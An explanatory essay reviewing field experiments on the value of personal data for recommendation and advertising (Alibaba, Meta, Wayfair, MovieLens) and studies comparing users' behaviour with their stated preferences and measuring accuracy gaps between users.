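*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 555,800 customers of the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba, run on an ordinary day in the summer of 2019. For about half of them, the model behind the home-page recommendations worked as usual, using their demographics and their past browsing, clicks and purchases, along with data about products and sellers. For the other half, the researchers withheld all personal data from the model, so it recommended whatever was popular at the time. The search engine stayed the same for everyone.

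A companion paper on the same experiment, *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), reports that customers clicked on 4.5% of the recommended products they saw when the model had personal data and on 1.1% when it didn't. Average spending through the recommendations was 81% lower without personal data.

Many customers then looked for things themselves. The table shows the average change per customer when the model lost its personal data.

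| | Through recommendations | Through search | Share of the loss that search made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products viewed | −39.0 | +8.5 | 22% |
| Clicks | −4.4 | +0.3 | 7% |
| Spending, in the study's units | −1.11 | +0.58 | 53% |

Harvard Business Review's *What If All Personal-Data Use Were Banned?* (2024) describes the result as an 81% decline in purchases, but that figure covers only purchases made through the recommendations. Yuan and colleagues report a 6.4% rise in search purchases. If 0.58 units is 6.4% of normal spending through search, customers normally spent about nine units through search and 1.4 through the recommendations, so their total spending through the two fell by roughly 5%.

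The searches also provide some evidence that the model had inferred people's interests correctly. Yuan and colleagues identified the category in which each customer had clicked most over the previous 30 days without buying anything. When the home page showed fewer products from that category, customers searched more in it and used longer, more specific queries. When it showed fewer products from categories they weren't interested in, they did not search more in those categories.

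In two categories, however, the recommendations seem to have influenced what people wanted. Furniture (which on this platform includes pillows and tableware) and groceries appeal to almost everyone, so the model without personal data showed more than four times as many of them. Customers then also viewed 26% more of these products through search. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as new demand, though the home page may also have reminded people of things they already needed. Either way, a provider that treats a search for cushions as independent evidence of taste may be measuring the effect of its own home page.

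Without personal data, the model also recommended a much narrower range of products. According to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun works, the number of different products on the home page fell from 4 million to about 280,000. The top 1,000 received almost 90% of all views. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 54% of their views and 90% of their sales through the recommendations, while leading sellers lost 27% and 79%. Total views fell by about a third, so the leading sellers' share of views rose. According to USC Marshall's summary of the study (2023), browsing and purchases fell most among newer customers, women and people in smaller cities and towns.

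If Alibaba had kept the restriction in place, it would also have collected little new evidence about demand for the other 3.7 million products.

A model may need a fair amount of personal data before it is useful. In an experiment on a news site, *The Editor and the Algorithm* compared articles chosen by an algorithm with articles chosen by editors for one slot on the home page. The algorithm got about 4% more clicks overall. It did worse than the editors with readers it had little data on, but got 18.5% more clicks from readers with around 50 visits. The experiment randomised who saw the algorithm's choices but not how often people visited, so the pattern may arise partly because regular readers have more settled habits.

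### Purchases that Meta learns about from other companies

Alibaba's experiment removed data that the platform had mostly collected itself. Much of the data that advertising companies use is about off-service behaviour, which they can observe only with another company's help. For example, a shoe shop can add a few lines of code, called a pixel, to its website. When someone buys shoes there, the pixel sends a record of the sale to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta trains a model on these records to predict who else is likely to buy, and shows the shop's ads to those people.

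Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, tested what these reports are worth. For one week in autumn 2021, they ran the same experiment inside tens of thousands of live advertising campaigns:

1. They took a random 5% of the campaign's target audience and 5% of its budget, and Meta showed the ads to the people its model considered most likely to buy.
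2. They took another 5% of each, and Meta showed the ads to the people most likely to click on them. Meta can observe clicks without a pixel.
3. In both samples, they withheld the ads from a random tenth of the people, who saw the next advertiser's ad instead.

The third step is necessary because some people would have bought the product anyway. In this invented example, each version of the campaign costs $1,080. For each version, 9,000 people are eligible to see the ads, and Meta withholds them from another 1,000.

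| Meta looks for | Buyers among the 9,000 | Buyers among the 1,000 | Buyers expected among the 9,000 without ads | Extra customers | Cost per extra customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely buyers | 90 | 7 | 63 | 27 | $40 |
| Likely clickers | 84 | 7 | 63 | 21 | $51 |

In the real campaigns, the median cost of an extra customer was $38.16 when Meta looked for likely buyers. Looking for likely clickers instead brought in a median of 6.2 fewer extra customers per $1,000 spent. For a campaign with the median cost, that difference would raise the cost of an extra customer by 31%, to $49.93. An advertiser with the median weekly budget of $1,259 would then gain about 25 extra customers a week instead of 33.

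The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Half of the campaigns had seven or fewer buyers among the people eligible to see the ads, and at least half had none among the people Meta withheld them from. Wernerfelt and colleagues therefore pooled 70,909 campaigns and used a statistical model to separate real differences from noise. Without that model, the medians imply a rise of 55%.

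The researchers also kept only campaigns with at least three buyers in the first sample. This probably favours the first method a little, since some campaigns would have passed the threshold by luck. But the researchers report a similar percentage loss when they include all 187,922 campaigns.

The experiment changed what the model was meant to predict, but the model that predicted clicks still used some inputs derived from pixels. Because some off-service data remained, the 31% could understate the value of off-service data as a whole. The researchers also had to use a simpler click model than Meta's usual one. In a separate test, the simpler model raised the cost per purchase by 10%, which would exaggerate the loss, but the main result changed little when they allowed for this.

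About one campaign in ten would have gained more customers by targeting people likely to click rather than people likely to buy. Wernerfelt and colleagues suggest that a model trained to find buyers sometimes finds people who were going to buy anyway. If Joan has already decided to order running shoes, for example, she may see an ad for them just before she places the order. The model predicted her purchase correctly, but the ad didn't help her or the shop.

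The paper concludes that losing the data would hurt small advertisers most, but this depends on the measure.

| Past spending on Meta ads | Extra customers lost per $1,000 | Median cost per extra customer | Cost after the median loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 17.6 | $12.37 | $15.82 | 28% |
| Above the median | 3.8 | $74.06 | $103.03 | 39% |

Small advertisers lose more customers per dollar than large ones, partly because their ads already worked better, but large advertisers lose more in percentage terms. Wernerfelt and colleagues prefer the per-dollar measure because a percentage depends on both the loss and the starting cost.

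These figures all measure people's responses to advertising, not whether they were glad they responded. The study's closest measure of satisfaction is a check on purchases during one week six months later. Ads aimed at likely buyers had produced more customers per dollar who were still buying. The ads may have matched people with products they liked, but those people could also have kept buying because they saw more ads.

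The experiment also measures only what one advertiser would lose by going without the data while others kept it. If every advertiser lost the data, ad prices would change and Meta would probably develop other ways of choosing an audience. Two of the four researchers, Nils Wernerfelt and Robert Moakler, worked at Meta during the study, and Moakler owned shares in the company. Meta could check the paper for confidential information but could not block publication over the results.

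Off-service data can be useful outside advertising too. Wernerfelt and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment by Lei and colleagues in which restricting data had an economically meaningful effect on how often people clicked a search engine's suggestions.

### One shopper who looks like several

A service can also lose track of what people do on its own website. Wayfair, an American online furniture retailer, can build a customer's history only if it recognises her when she returns. Among shoppers looking for dining chairs, about 38% logged in and Wayfair recognised another 38% from cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser. It never recognised the remaining 24%.

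Apple's Safari browser deletes many of these cookies after seven days without a visit. The median gap between visits by people shopping for dining chairs is eight days. Someone who looks at blue chairs and returns eight days later may therefore appear to be a new customer. Lin and Misra analysed this fragmentation problem across devices, but here it also splits one person's visits over time.

Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, began by measuring the value of intact browsing histories. Zuber works at Wayfair, which ran the experiment on 9 million people from January 2020 to December 2021. The company showed one random group of customers lists of products ranked to fit their browsing, and showed another group lists of bestsellers. Alibaba's experiment lasted seven hours, which was too short to show whether people were happy with what they bought.

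Among 635,267 people who looked for dining chairs, those who saw personalised lists were 1.4% more likely to buy something, made 2.4% more purchases and took 3.6% fewer days to decide. Personalisation had no detectable effect on clicks, so anyone who measured only clicks would have concluded that the histories were useless.

Korganbekova and Zuber also measured repeat purchases, which are better evidence of preferences than a first purchase. People often buy one or two dining chairs to try and order the rest later, so a second order suggests that they liked the first. Customers were 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category when they saw personalised lists. There was no clear difference after a week, but one appeared by 30 days and lasted for at least 500 days.

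They also report 10% fewer returns, but only when people who saw personalised lists bought a product that Wayfair had ranked for them. When people in the same group bought something else, they were about as likely to return it as people who saw bestsellers were to return their purchases. People were randomly assigned to see personalised lists but chose what to buy, so the drop in returns is weaker evidence than the repeat purchases. The personalised products included some that the shopper had already clicked on, and people may be less likely to return something they have looked at more than once, even without personalisation.

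The two experiments measured different things, so Wayfair's effects of 1% or 2% are not directly comparable with Alibaba's 81%. Wayfair's figures cover all of a shopper's purchases in the category, however she found the product, so the closer comparison is with the drop of roughly 5% in Alibaba's combined spending. Wayfair's customers had also asked for dining chairs before they saw a list, so Wayfair already knew a great deal about what they wanted. Both groups saw the same list on their first visit, when Wayfair had no history to use.

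**Retraining on broken histories.** The experiment switched personalisation off completely, but a retailer whose customers use Safari would still personalise with whatever data it had left. To estimate the effect of Safari's rule, Korganbekova and Zuber did the following:

1. They deleted everything except the latest seven days of each customer's browsing.
2. They retrained Wayfair's own algorithm on the shortened histories and had it produce new rankings.
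3. They simulated how customers would scroll, click and buy with those rankings, using a model of shopping behaviour that they had fitted to data from the experiment.

The algorithm's predictions became nearly 50% less accurate. In the simulation, consumer welfare, the value of what people buy minus the cost of searching for it, fell by 30%, from $25 to $18. Small sellers and sellers of unusual products lost 8.6% of their revenue, while larger sellers were almost unaffected. The researchers also simulated Google's plan, since dropped, to have its Chrome browser block the cookies that track people across websites. The estimated losses were larger under this plan, which would have affected the 26% of visitors who arrived through display advertising.

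Earlier experiments that shortened people's histories could check predictions against hidden ratings, but the estimate of shoppers' welfare loss depends on the model of shopping behaviour, so it is less well established than the drop in accuracy. A June 2024 draft by Korganbekova and Zuber reported the same drop in accuracy but put the welfare loss at 19% and the small sellers' loss at 5.6%. By December the estimates had risen by about half. Shriver (2024), who discussed the paper at a US Federal Trade Commission conference, thought welfare losses of 20% to 30% seemed large and might result from the data or from modelling choices.

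In the simulation, the losses fell most heavily on shoppers who care a lot about price and on those who find searching a burden. With less relevant products at the top of the list, they left sooner or bought something that suited them less. The retrained algorithm also had too little data about small sellers and favoured popular products, as Alibaba's model did without personal data. This agrees with the experiment, in which personalised lists raised revenue by 30% to 87% for sellers with few products and by 3% to 6% for those with many.

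Wayfair would lose little immediate profit, because large sellers' products are easier and cheaper to ship. A retailer that looked only at its profits could therefore miss most of the harm to its customers and small sellers.

Korganbekova and Zuber propose that retailers use an algorithm to estimate which known customer a returning visitor is likely to be, based on the device's internet address and detailed behaviour on the site. The retailer then ranks products using that customer's history. In their simulations, this recovered up to 56% of consumers' lost welfare and up to 73% of small sellers' lost revenue.

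Shriver objects that an algorithm that identifies people very accurately leaves them with no effective privacy. Safari deletes the cookies to stop websites from following people indefinitely, and a retailer that identifies them anyway defeats that purpose. The gain in accuracy and the loss of privacy both come from linking today's visit to last month's. Shriver asks how high the probability of a correct match should be allowed to be, which can't be determined from the simulations.

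Jin (2024), the other discussant, pointed out that if legitimate websites can get round the restrictions with machine learning, so can risky ones. She asked whether consumers should specify which sites may track them. Joan could then let the bookshop track her and refuse all other sites, so the bookshop would not need to guess.

### When the people who leave are not typical

If people can choose whether a service tracks them, those who refuse are unlikely to be a random sample. Asking for consent can therefore make a model look more accurate even as the provider loses information. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by hiding data from users selected at random.

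Suppose a shop has 100 customers who each visit five times a month. Twenty of them dislike tracking and clear their cookies after every visit, so each one looks like five different people. A new rule then requires the shop to ask for consent. Those 20 refuse, stop clearing their cookies and disappear from the log.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real customers in the log | 100 | 80 |
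| Apparent customers in the log | 180 | 80 |
| Average visits per apparent customer | 2.8 | 5 |

The shop has lost a fifth of its records, but the average history is almost twice as long. The 100 apparent strangers with one visit each, who were the hardest to predict, are gone. If the shop tests its model on the remaining customers, average accuracy will probably rise, even though the shop now has no data about 20 people.

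Whether this harms the 20 depends on how much their tastes differ from everyone else's. If they buy the same things, the shop can serve them reasonably well by recommending popular books. But if people who refuse tracking are more likely to want books about illness or debt, the shop's log would understate demand for those books, and the model would recommend them too rarely, even to customers who agreed to tracking. These records are missing not at random, like Ben's unrated dramas.

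Selective refusal also affects what the field experiments can measure. Meta could not observe purchases in physical shops or purchases by people who had opted out of tracking, for example through the prompt Apple introduced on iPhones in 2021. Wernerfelt and colleagues note that these missing purchases don't affect their main comparison if they are equally common with both ways of choosing an audience. If one method reached more people who had opted out, the estimate would shift, and the purchase data alone couldn't show by how much.

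### Films that people watch elsewhere

A provider can also add to its record by asking people about things it can't observe. MovieLens, a non-commercial website run by a research group at the University of Minnesota, recommends films but doesn't show them, so people watch them elsewhere and then rate them on the site. Someone who hasn't rated a film may have watched it, decided against it or never heard of it.

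*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on MovieLens with more than 1,000 users over six months. For each user, the researchers took the 750 films the site would have been most likely to recommend and randomly divided them into three groups with similar predicted ratings. The site could recommend films in the first group. It never recommended those in the second, but the researchers asked about them in surveys, so the user at least had to think about them. Films in the third group were neither recommended nor included in the surveys.

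| Treatment of the film | Share of films the user went on to watch |
|---|---|
| Neither recommended nor in a survey | 1.2% |
| In a survey only | 1.4% |
| Eligible for recommendation, and for surveys | 3.0% |

Bringing a film to someone's attention alone therefore had a small effect, and recommending it had a much larger one. The surveys, in which users reported what rating they expected to give films they hadn't seen and how sure they were, suggest why. People were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about. When they had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction. Users were also more likely to read about recommended films, opening the details page for about 5.7% of them and 1.2% of the others.

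These results complicate any test that counts a recommendation as correct when the user follows it. The model predicted similar ratings for the films in all three groups, yet users were two and a half times as likely to watch a film from the first group as one from the third. A provider that looked only at the recommended films would credit its model for choices that the recommendations had helped to cause. Some of the difference could also come from reporting, if people are more likely to return and rate a film when the site suggested it.

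Surveys about unseen films can fill a gap in viewing records. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) describes moving the questions from a separate survey to a row of eight films on the home page. Three of the films were picked at random from a large pool, four came from the user's top recommendations and one was a recent release. Users gave each unseen film an expected rating from 0.5 to 5 stars and rated how sure they were from 1 to 5.

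The two answers separate people who look identical in a viewing log. Someone certain they would give a Korean drama one star probably doesn't want to see it, while someone who guesses three stars with no confidence may only need more information. If the bookshop asked Joan the same two questions about Norwegian poetry, it could find out whether she had rejected it or never thought about it, without waiting for her to buy a book.

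The answers are still only expectations, and people can be wrong about what they will enjoy. They are also incomplete, because users chose whether to respond. The researchers began in March 2023 with a pool of about 10,000 films and cut it to about 1,100 in July, after seeing how many people answered. The smaller pool gave them more answers per film, but it left out most of the catalogue and leaned towards popular films. The published data record each time the site showed a user a question, along with any answer, so that others can study who responds.

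## Studies comparing what users do with what they say they want

MovieLens asked people about films they hadn't watched. Social media researchers ask users similar questions about posts, such as whether they want to see more like this one. They compare the answers, called stated preferences, with a ranking based on engagement (clicks, replies, shares and viewing time). If the ranking reflects what people want, the posts near the top should be the ones they say they want.

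Suppose Joan also uses a social network, where today's posts include an insult aimed at a politician she supports and a friend's photo of a bookcase he has built. The network's model predicts a 30% chance that she will reply to the insult and a 5% chance that she will reply to the photo, so it ranks the insult first. Both predictions may be accurate, but if a researcher asked Joan, she would put the photo first because she regretted the last argument she got into.

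### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users whether they wanted the kinds of posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for them (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). A browser extension recorded the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. This second list reflected people's own choices about whom to follow, but not the model's predictions about them. Participants saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

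On average, users rated posts from the engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than posts from the chronological list. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random post from the engagement ranking would be rated higher than a random post from the chronological list about 52% of the time. Among political posts, those from the engagement ranking scored 0.18 standard deviations lower, so they would be rated higher only about 45% of the time. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. The engagement ranking also favoured angry posts, especially among political ones, and posts hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies.

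Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 posts 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and took the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking.

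With only three possible scores, many posts tie, so the tie-breaking rule matters a great deal. Ranking hostile posts lower in ties, instead of breaking ties at random, produced a feed with much less hostility and no more posts from the reader's own side than the other feeds. A provider may therefore be able to avoid the side effect without overriding anyone's stated preferences. But nobody used either simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have enjoyed them or kept coming back. The pool was also small, at twenty posts, and the engagement ranking had picked about half of them. People might welcome civil posts from political opponents if the pool contained more such posts.

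A later study of the same site, by then called X, asked people about their values instead of individual posts. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared 715 users' answers to a survey of 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, with the values expressed in their feeds. According to 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, posts from accounts that people followed reflected their stated values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that went against those values. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) attributes this to people engaging more with posts they disagree with, because the algorithm treats even an angry reply as a sign of interest.

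A clash with someone's values is weaker evidence than a direct "no", since a person who values humility may still enjoy a footballer's boasting. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct preference by letting people choose how much weight their feed should give each value. The resulting ranking had an average Kendall's tau of 0.06 with the engagement ranking, meaning the two put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order. Tau varied widely between people. It was 0.67 for one person, or agreement on about five pairs in six, and −0.57 for another, or agreement on about one in five.

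### Feeds curated by young adults

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports on 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who built news feeds by hand. Participants first had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them significantly more. The researchers had excluded four people whose reactions and coins didn't conflict, so the sample can't show how common the conflict is.

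In an interview, each participant chose one of three invented people, such as a 21-year-old conservative, and built an ideal feed for that person from 15 real Facebook posts. The researchers compared each ideal feed with one that ranked the same posts by the engagement they had received on Facebook.

They measured the similarity of the two feeds with rank-biased overlap, which compares the top post of each list, then the top two, then the top three and so on, giving less weight to each deeper comparison. Suppose the engagement order is A, B, C, D, a participant's order is C, D, A, B, and each weight is half the one before. The comparison of all four posts takes all the remaining weight, because both lists contain the same posts from there on.

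| Posts compared | Engagement feed | Curated feed | Share in common | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | A | C | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Top 2 | A, B | C, D | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Top 3 | A, B, C | C, D, A | 2/3 | 1/8 | 0.08 |
| All 4 | A, B, C, D | C, D, A, B | 1 | 1/8 | 0.13 |

The overlap between this participant's order and the engagement order is about 0.21, lower than the average of about 0.47 for random orders of the four posts.

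Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in the real feeds. The feeds that participants curated overlapped with the engagement feed significantly less than random selections from the 15 posts did. If engagement had been unrelated to what participants thought worth showing, the two overlaps would have been about the same. The lower overlap means that participants tended to leave out the most engaging posts or put them near the bottom.

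This is weaker evidence about real services than it seems. The researchers deliberately mixed reliable sources with conspiracy theories and highly partisan pages, and a pool of posts about gardening might have produced no such conflict. The engagement feed was also the same for everyone, whereas a real service predicts what each user will engage with.

The top posts in the curated feeds came from more trustworthy sources than those in the engagement feed, according to two organisations that rate news outlets. The difference was smaller further down the feeds because both drew on the same 15 posts. Political variety was about the same in both, although the curated feeds leaned left and the engagement feed leaned right. Kim and colleagues take this to suggest that following stated preferences need not create echo chambers. But Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by people's ratings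 of their own feeds removed many posts from their political opponents. People may choose a more balanced mix of news for somebody else than for themselves, which could explain the difference.

Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, imagining themselves as a company trying to attract or hold people's attention. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which of the news sources were reliable. A provider that followed these two participants' selections would have misread their preference, even though they had stated it clearly.

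### A feed built from an interview

People can also leave out much of what they want when they describe it. Popowski, Wu and colleagues tested one remedy in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (February 2026). They asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like, then randomly assigned each person to one of two ways of writing a better description. One group answered questions from a language model. The other filled in a form with instructions to consider the same things, including the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel while reading it and what to leave out.

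The interviewer asked about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then qualities such as tone. After each answer, the participant said whether the preference was mild, ordinary or essential. A language model then used each description to filter and rank up to 20,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Participants compared the feeds from their first and second descriptions without being told which was which.

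| How people wrote the second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Structured form | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview clearly improved on people's first descriptions, while the form made no significant difference. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feeds from their first descriptions. Many of those who used the form barely changed what they had written, and some said they didn't know what to write.

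The interview brought out details that people had taken for granted. One participant asked for live scores, injury reports and trade rumours, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which sports they meant, they named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Another wanted news about "my community", which turned out to mean northeast Ohio. A third had named two favourite teams, and their first feed contained a lot of opinion. When asked about tone, they said that factual updates were essential.

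The experiment compared the interview with people's own descriptions, not with a feed trained on their behaviour. The first participant's favourite sports would soon have been clear from a behavioural log, and many services can estimate where someone lives. Tone and purpose are harder to infer from a log, since a fan may open every wild transfer rumour but would rather read confirmed news. Clicks also give little evidence of which preferences are essential, or of which unpleasant posts someone wants to rule out before seeing any. An interview would therefore probably add most in these areas, but the experiment didn't test an interview combined with a log.

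More detail sometimes made the feed worse. Some people who preferred their first feed found the interview feed repetitive. One Star Wars fan got posts that seemed unrelated to Star Wars, probably because too few posts met all the other conditions and the ranking gave those conditions too much weight. Popowski and colleagues suggest telling users during the interview when their requests are hard to satisfy together.

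The interview may also have created some of the preferences it recorded. Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and sometimes copied and pasted them. Interviewed participants also rated the feed from their first description lower than the form group rated theirs, perhaps because they had become clearer about what they wanted, or just pickier. Some may have recognised the feed they had worked harder on and favoured it. The study ended the same day, so it can't show whether people would still have liked their feeds a week later.

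### Reasons to doubt statements and behaviour

Someone who says she wants science news may be describing the person she would like to be, and may also want to look good to the researcher. Kim and colleagues had participants choose for an invented person partly to reduce the pressure to look good, but this made the answers less informative about participants' own tastes. If someone asks for science news and then scrolls past every science post, the scrolling alone doesn't show whether she was insincere or lacked the self-control to act on her stated preference, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

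The people who answer may also differ from typical users. In the Twitter study, 53% of participants were aged 18 to 34 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a national survey. Participants also had to install an extension. They answered several questions about each of about 20 posts, so some may have stopped paying attention despite the researchers' checks.

Behaviour can also misrepresent what users want, often without their realising it. In *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 585 people viewed screenshots of a popular Reddit feed and picked one to three posts out of ten that they wanted to read. Everyone saw the same posts, but the researchers rotated their order. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being picked by about 40%, so a post with a 20% chance at the top would have about a 13%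 chance lower down. People rarely mentioned position when they explained their choices.

That result is a reason to distrust both people's behaviour and their explanations of it. Their judgements of the posts were more reliable, since position had no significant effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found a post. A provider can use propensity weighting to correct clicks for position, but habit is harder to correct for. If someone opens the app whenever she waits for a bus, her log will contain many views of whatever was at the top.

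Surveys can also have the same exposure gap as logs, if researchers ask only about posts already in a person's feed.

When users' behaviour conflicts with what they say they want, the better guide probably depends on the reason for the conflict. People reply to political insults for reasons that have little to do with wanting more of them, so if they say they don't want more, that deserves more weight than the reply. If someone asks for documentaries but watches comedies every night and goes to bed content, her viewing may be the better evidence, but a provider would need to ask her about the comedies afterwards to find out. In PRISM-X, explicit feedback and behaviour often disagreed even when they were recorded minutes apart.

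### Survey answers in working services

Because no service can ask about every post, some ask a few users about a few items, train a model to predict the answers, and use its predictions for everyone. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matched their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Viewers agreed with 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules, and with 63.2% of those identified by a model trained on the survey answers. The model also found 66.1% of the videos that viewers considered a match, up from 45.4%. Reels now uses the model's predictions to help rank videos.

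Most users never answer a survey, so the model has to predict their answers from their behaviour and from facts about the video. It learns how to interpret that behaviour from the users who do answer. For example, it might learn that people who watch a clip to the end without liking or sharing it often say it didn't interest them.

The video app Kuaishou asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those who see it respond. With less than one answer per 10,000 views, the behavioural data would far outweigh the answers in ordinary training. Their system, EASQ, therefore learns from the answers in a separate part of the model, which then shifts the main ranking towards videos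 that people said they were satisfied with. By August 2026, *DrEM* (2026) was using EASQ as a production-grade baseline for further improvements.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), by another team at Meta, tested which of three questions best predicts whether people come back. The team collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question in 18 countries. They then added each question's answers to a model that already used people's past activity to predict whether they would return the next day.

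| Question added to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |

Only the first question made a significant difference, and it asks most directly about what the company wants to predict. Joan could truthfully say both that she is very likely to return for more clips about back pain and that they weren't worth her time. A provider that chose its survey question by how well it predicts return visits would use the first answer and discard the second, although the second is closer to her reflective preference.

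All three systems improved results in live tests, but the effects on return visits were tiny where the researchers published a figure.

| System | Live test | Return visits | What users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reels, interest match | Over 10 million users | Improved | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.84% |
| Meta, likelihood of returning | 14 days | Sessions per user up 0.03% | "Not interested" feedback down 2.6% |
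| Kuaishou, satisfaction | 7 days, in two parts of the app | Seven-day retention measure up 0.04% in both | "Satisfied" up 0.9% and 0.5%, "dissatisfied" down 0.7% and 1.1% |

Interest match improved retention on Reels even though it didn't help predict who would return. The two results are compatible because a person's answer about one video can be a poor predictor of her next visit, while slightly improving every video she sees can still make her a little more likely to come back.

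The gains in reported satisfaction are less convincing than they look, because Reels and Kuaishou measured them with the same questions they had used for training. A model can get better at choosing videos that get good answers from the kind of people who respond, without doing much for anyone else. Kuaishou also asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, so it seldom hears from people who dislike a video and swipe away at once. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their question at random, including on videos that people had skipped, and gave more weight to answers from the kinds of users who seldom respond. The weighting corrects for differences in age, region and activity, but not for a tendency to answer only when annoyed.

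None of these tests asked people weeks later whether the service had been good for them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a report from a workshop on industry practice, described wider use of surveys about individual items as one of the most promising near-term strategies. It also found little public evidence on whether platforms can use surveys to steer rankings towards long-term outcomes such as wellbeing.

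## Which users are inferred least accurately

Meta and Kuaishou measured average improvements across many users, which don't show whether a service serves some groups badly. Suppose a bookshop's model predicts which of two books a customer will choose. It is right 80% of the time for 90 customers who mostly read bestsellers and 55% of the time for ten who mostly read poetry, so its average accuracy is 77.5%. A new model is right 82% of the time for the 90 and 37% of the time for the ten. Its average is also 77.5%, because the two-point gain for the 90 offsets the 18-point loss for the ten. A shop that checked only the average would see no reason to keep the old model, even though the new one is less accurate than a coin toss for the poetry readers.

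### Groups and individuals

An accuracy gap is the difference in prediction quality between two groups of users. In this example, the new model widens the gap from 25 points to 45. Researchers group users by age or gender, as Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues did in 2018, or by taste or how much they use a service.

They can also compare individuals. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, distinguish group fairness, which usually means that groups get recommendations of similar average quality, from individual fairness, which means that similar users get similar treatment. In practice, researchers often measure individual fairness by how evenly quality is spread across all users. One measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

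Gini = average difference between two users' scores / (2 × average score),

where the first average covers every pairing of users, including each user with herself. A value of 0 means that everyone has the same score. Suppose two women score 0 and 1, and two men both score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so the Gini coefficient between groups is 0, but across the four individuals it is 0.375.

Rampisela and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They gave people's histories of films, music or job applications to four open language models, and compared each model's top ten recommendations with what those people went on to choose. They grouped people by combinations of three attributes, such as gender, age and occupation. The table shows the results for GLM-4-9B, which was the best of the four at recommending films and music.

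| Recommendations | Users tested | Groups | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 620 | 12 | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| Music | 16,611 | 29 | 0.162 | 0.462 |
| Jobs | 523 | 36 | 0.828 | 0.956 |

For films and music, quality varied little between groups but widely between individuals. Dividing people by more attributes at once revealed larger differences between groups, because broader groups had averaged some of them out.

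The figures for individuals probably exaggerate how unequally the model served people. In the film data, 37.7% of users got at least one correct recommendation in their top ten. If every user had the same 37.7% chance of success, and scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Gini coefficient would still be 0.62. Much of the measured inequality could therefore be luck in a single short test. Researchers would need to test each person many times to find out which individuals a model consistently gets wrong.

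### Why some people are harder to infer

Most personalisation models fill the gaps in one person's record with evidence from similar people, so they are less accurate for users who resemble few others. Suppose a shop has 5,000 crime readers and 50 readers of Norwegian poetry, and one in ten of each group has rated a particular new book in their genre. The shop has 500 ratings of the crime novel and five of the poetry collection. If individual ratings typically differ from the group's average by one star, the shop's estimate of that average will typically be off by about 0.04 stars for the crime novel and 0.45 for the poetry collection.

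Training can make predictions less accurate for users with uncommon tastes, because it usually minimises the total error over everyone's data. Suppose 90% of customers would give a book five stars and the rest would give it one. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the single prediction with the smallest squared error is 4.6 stars. That is 0.4 stars too low for the majority and 3.6 stars too high for the minority.

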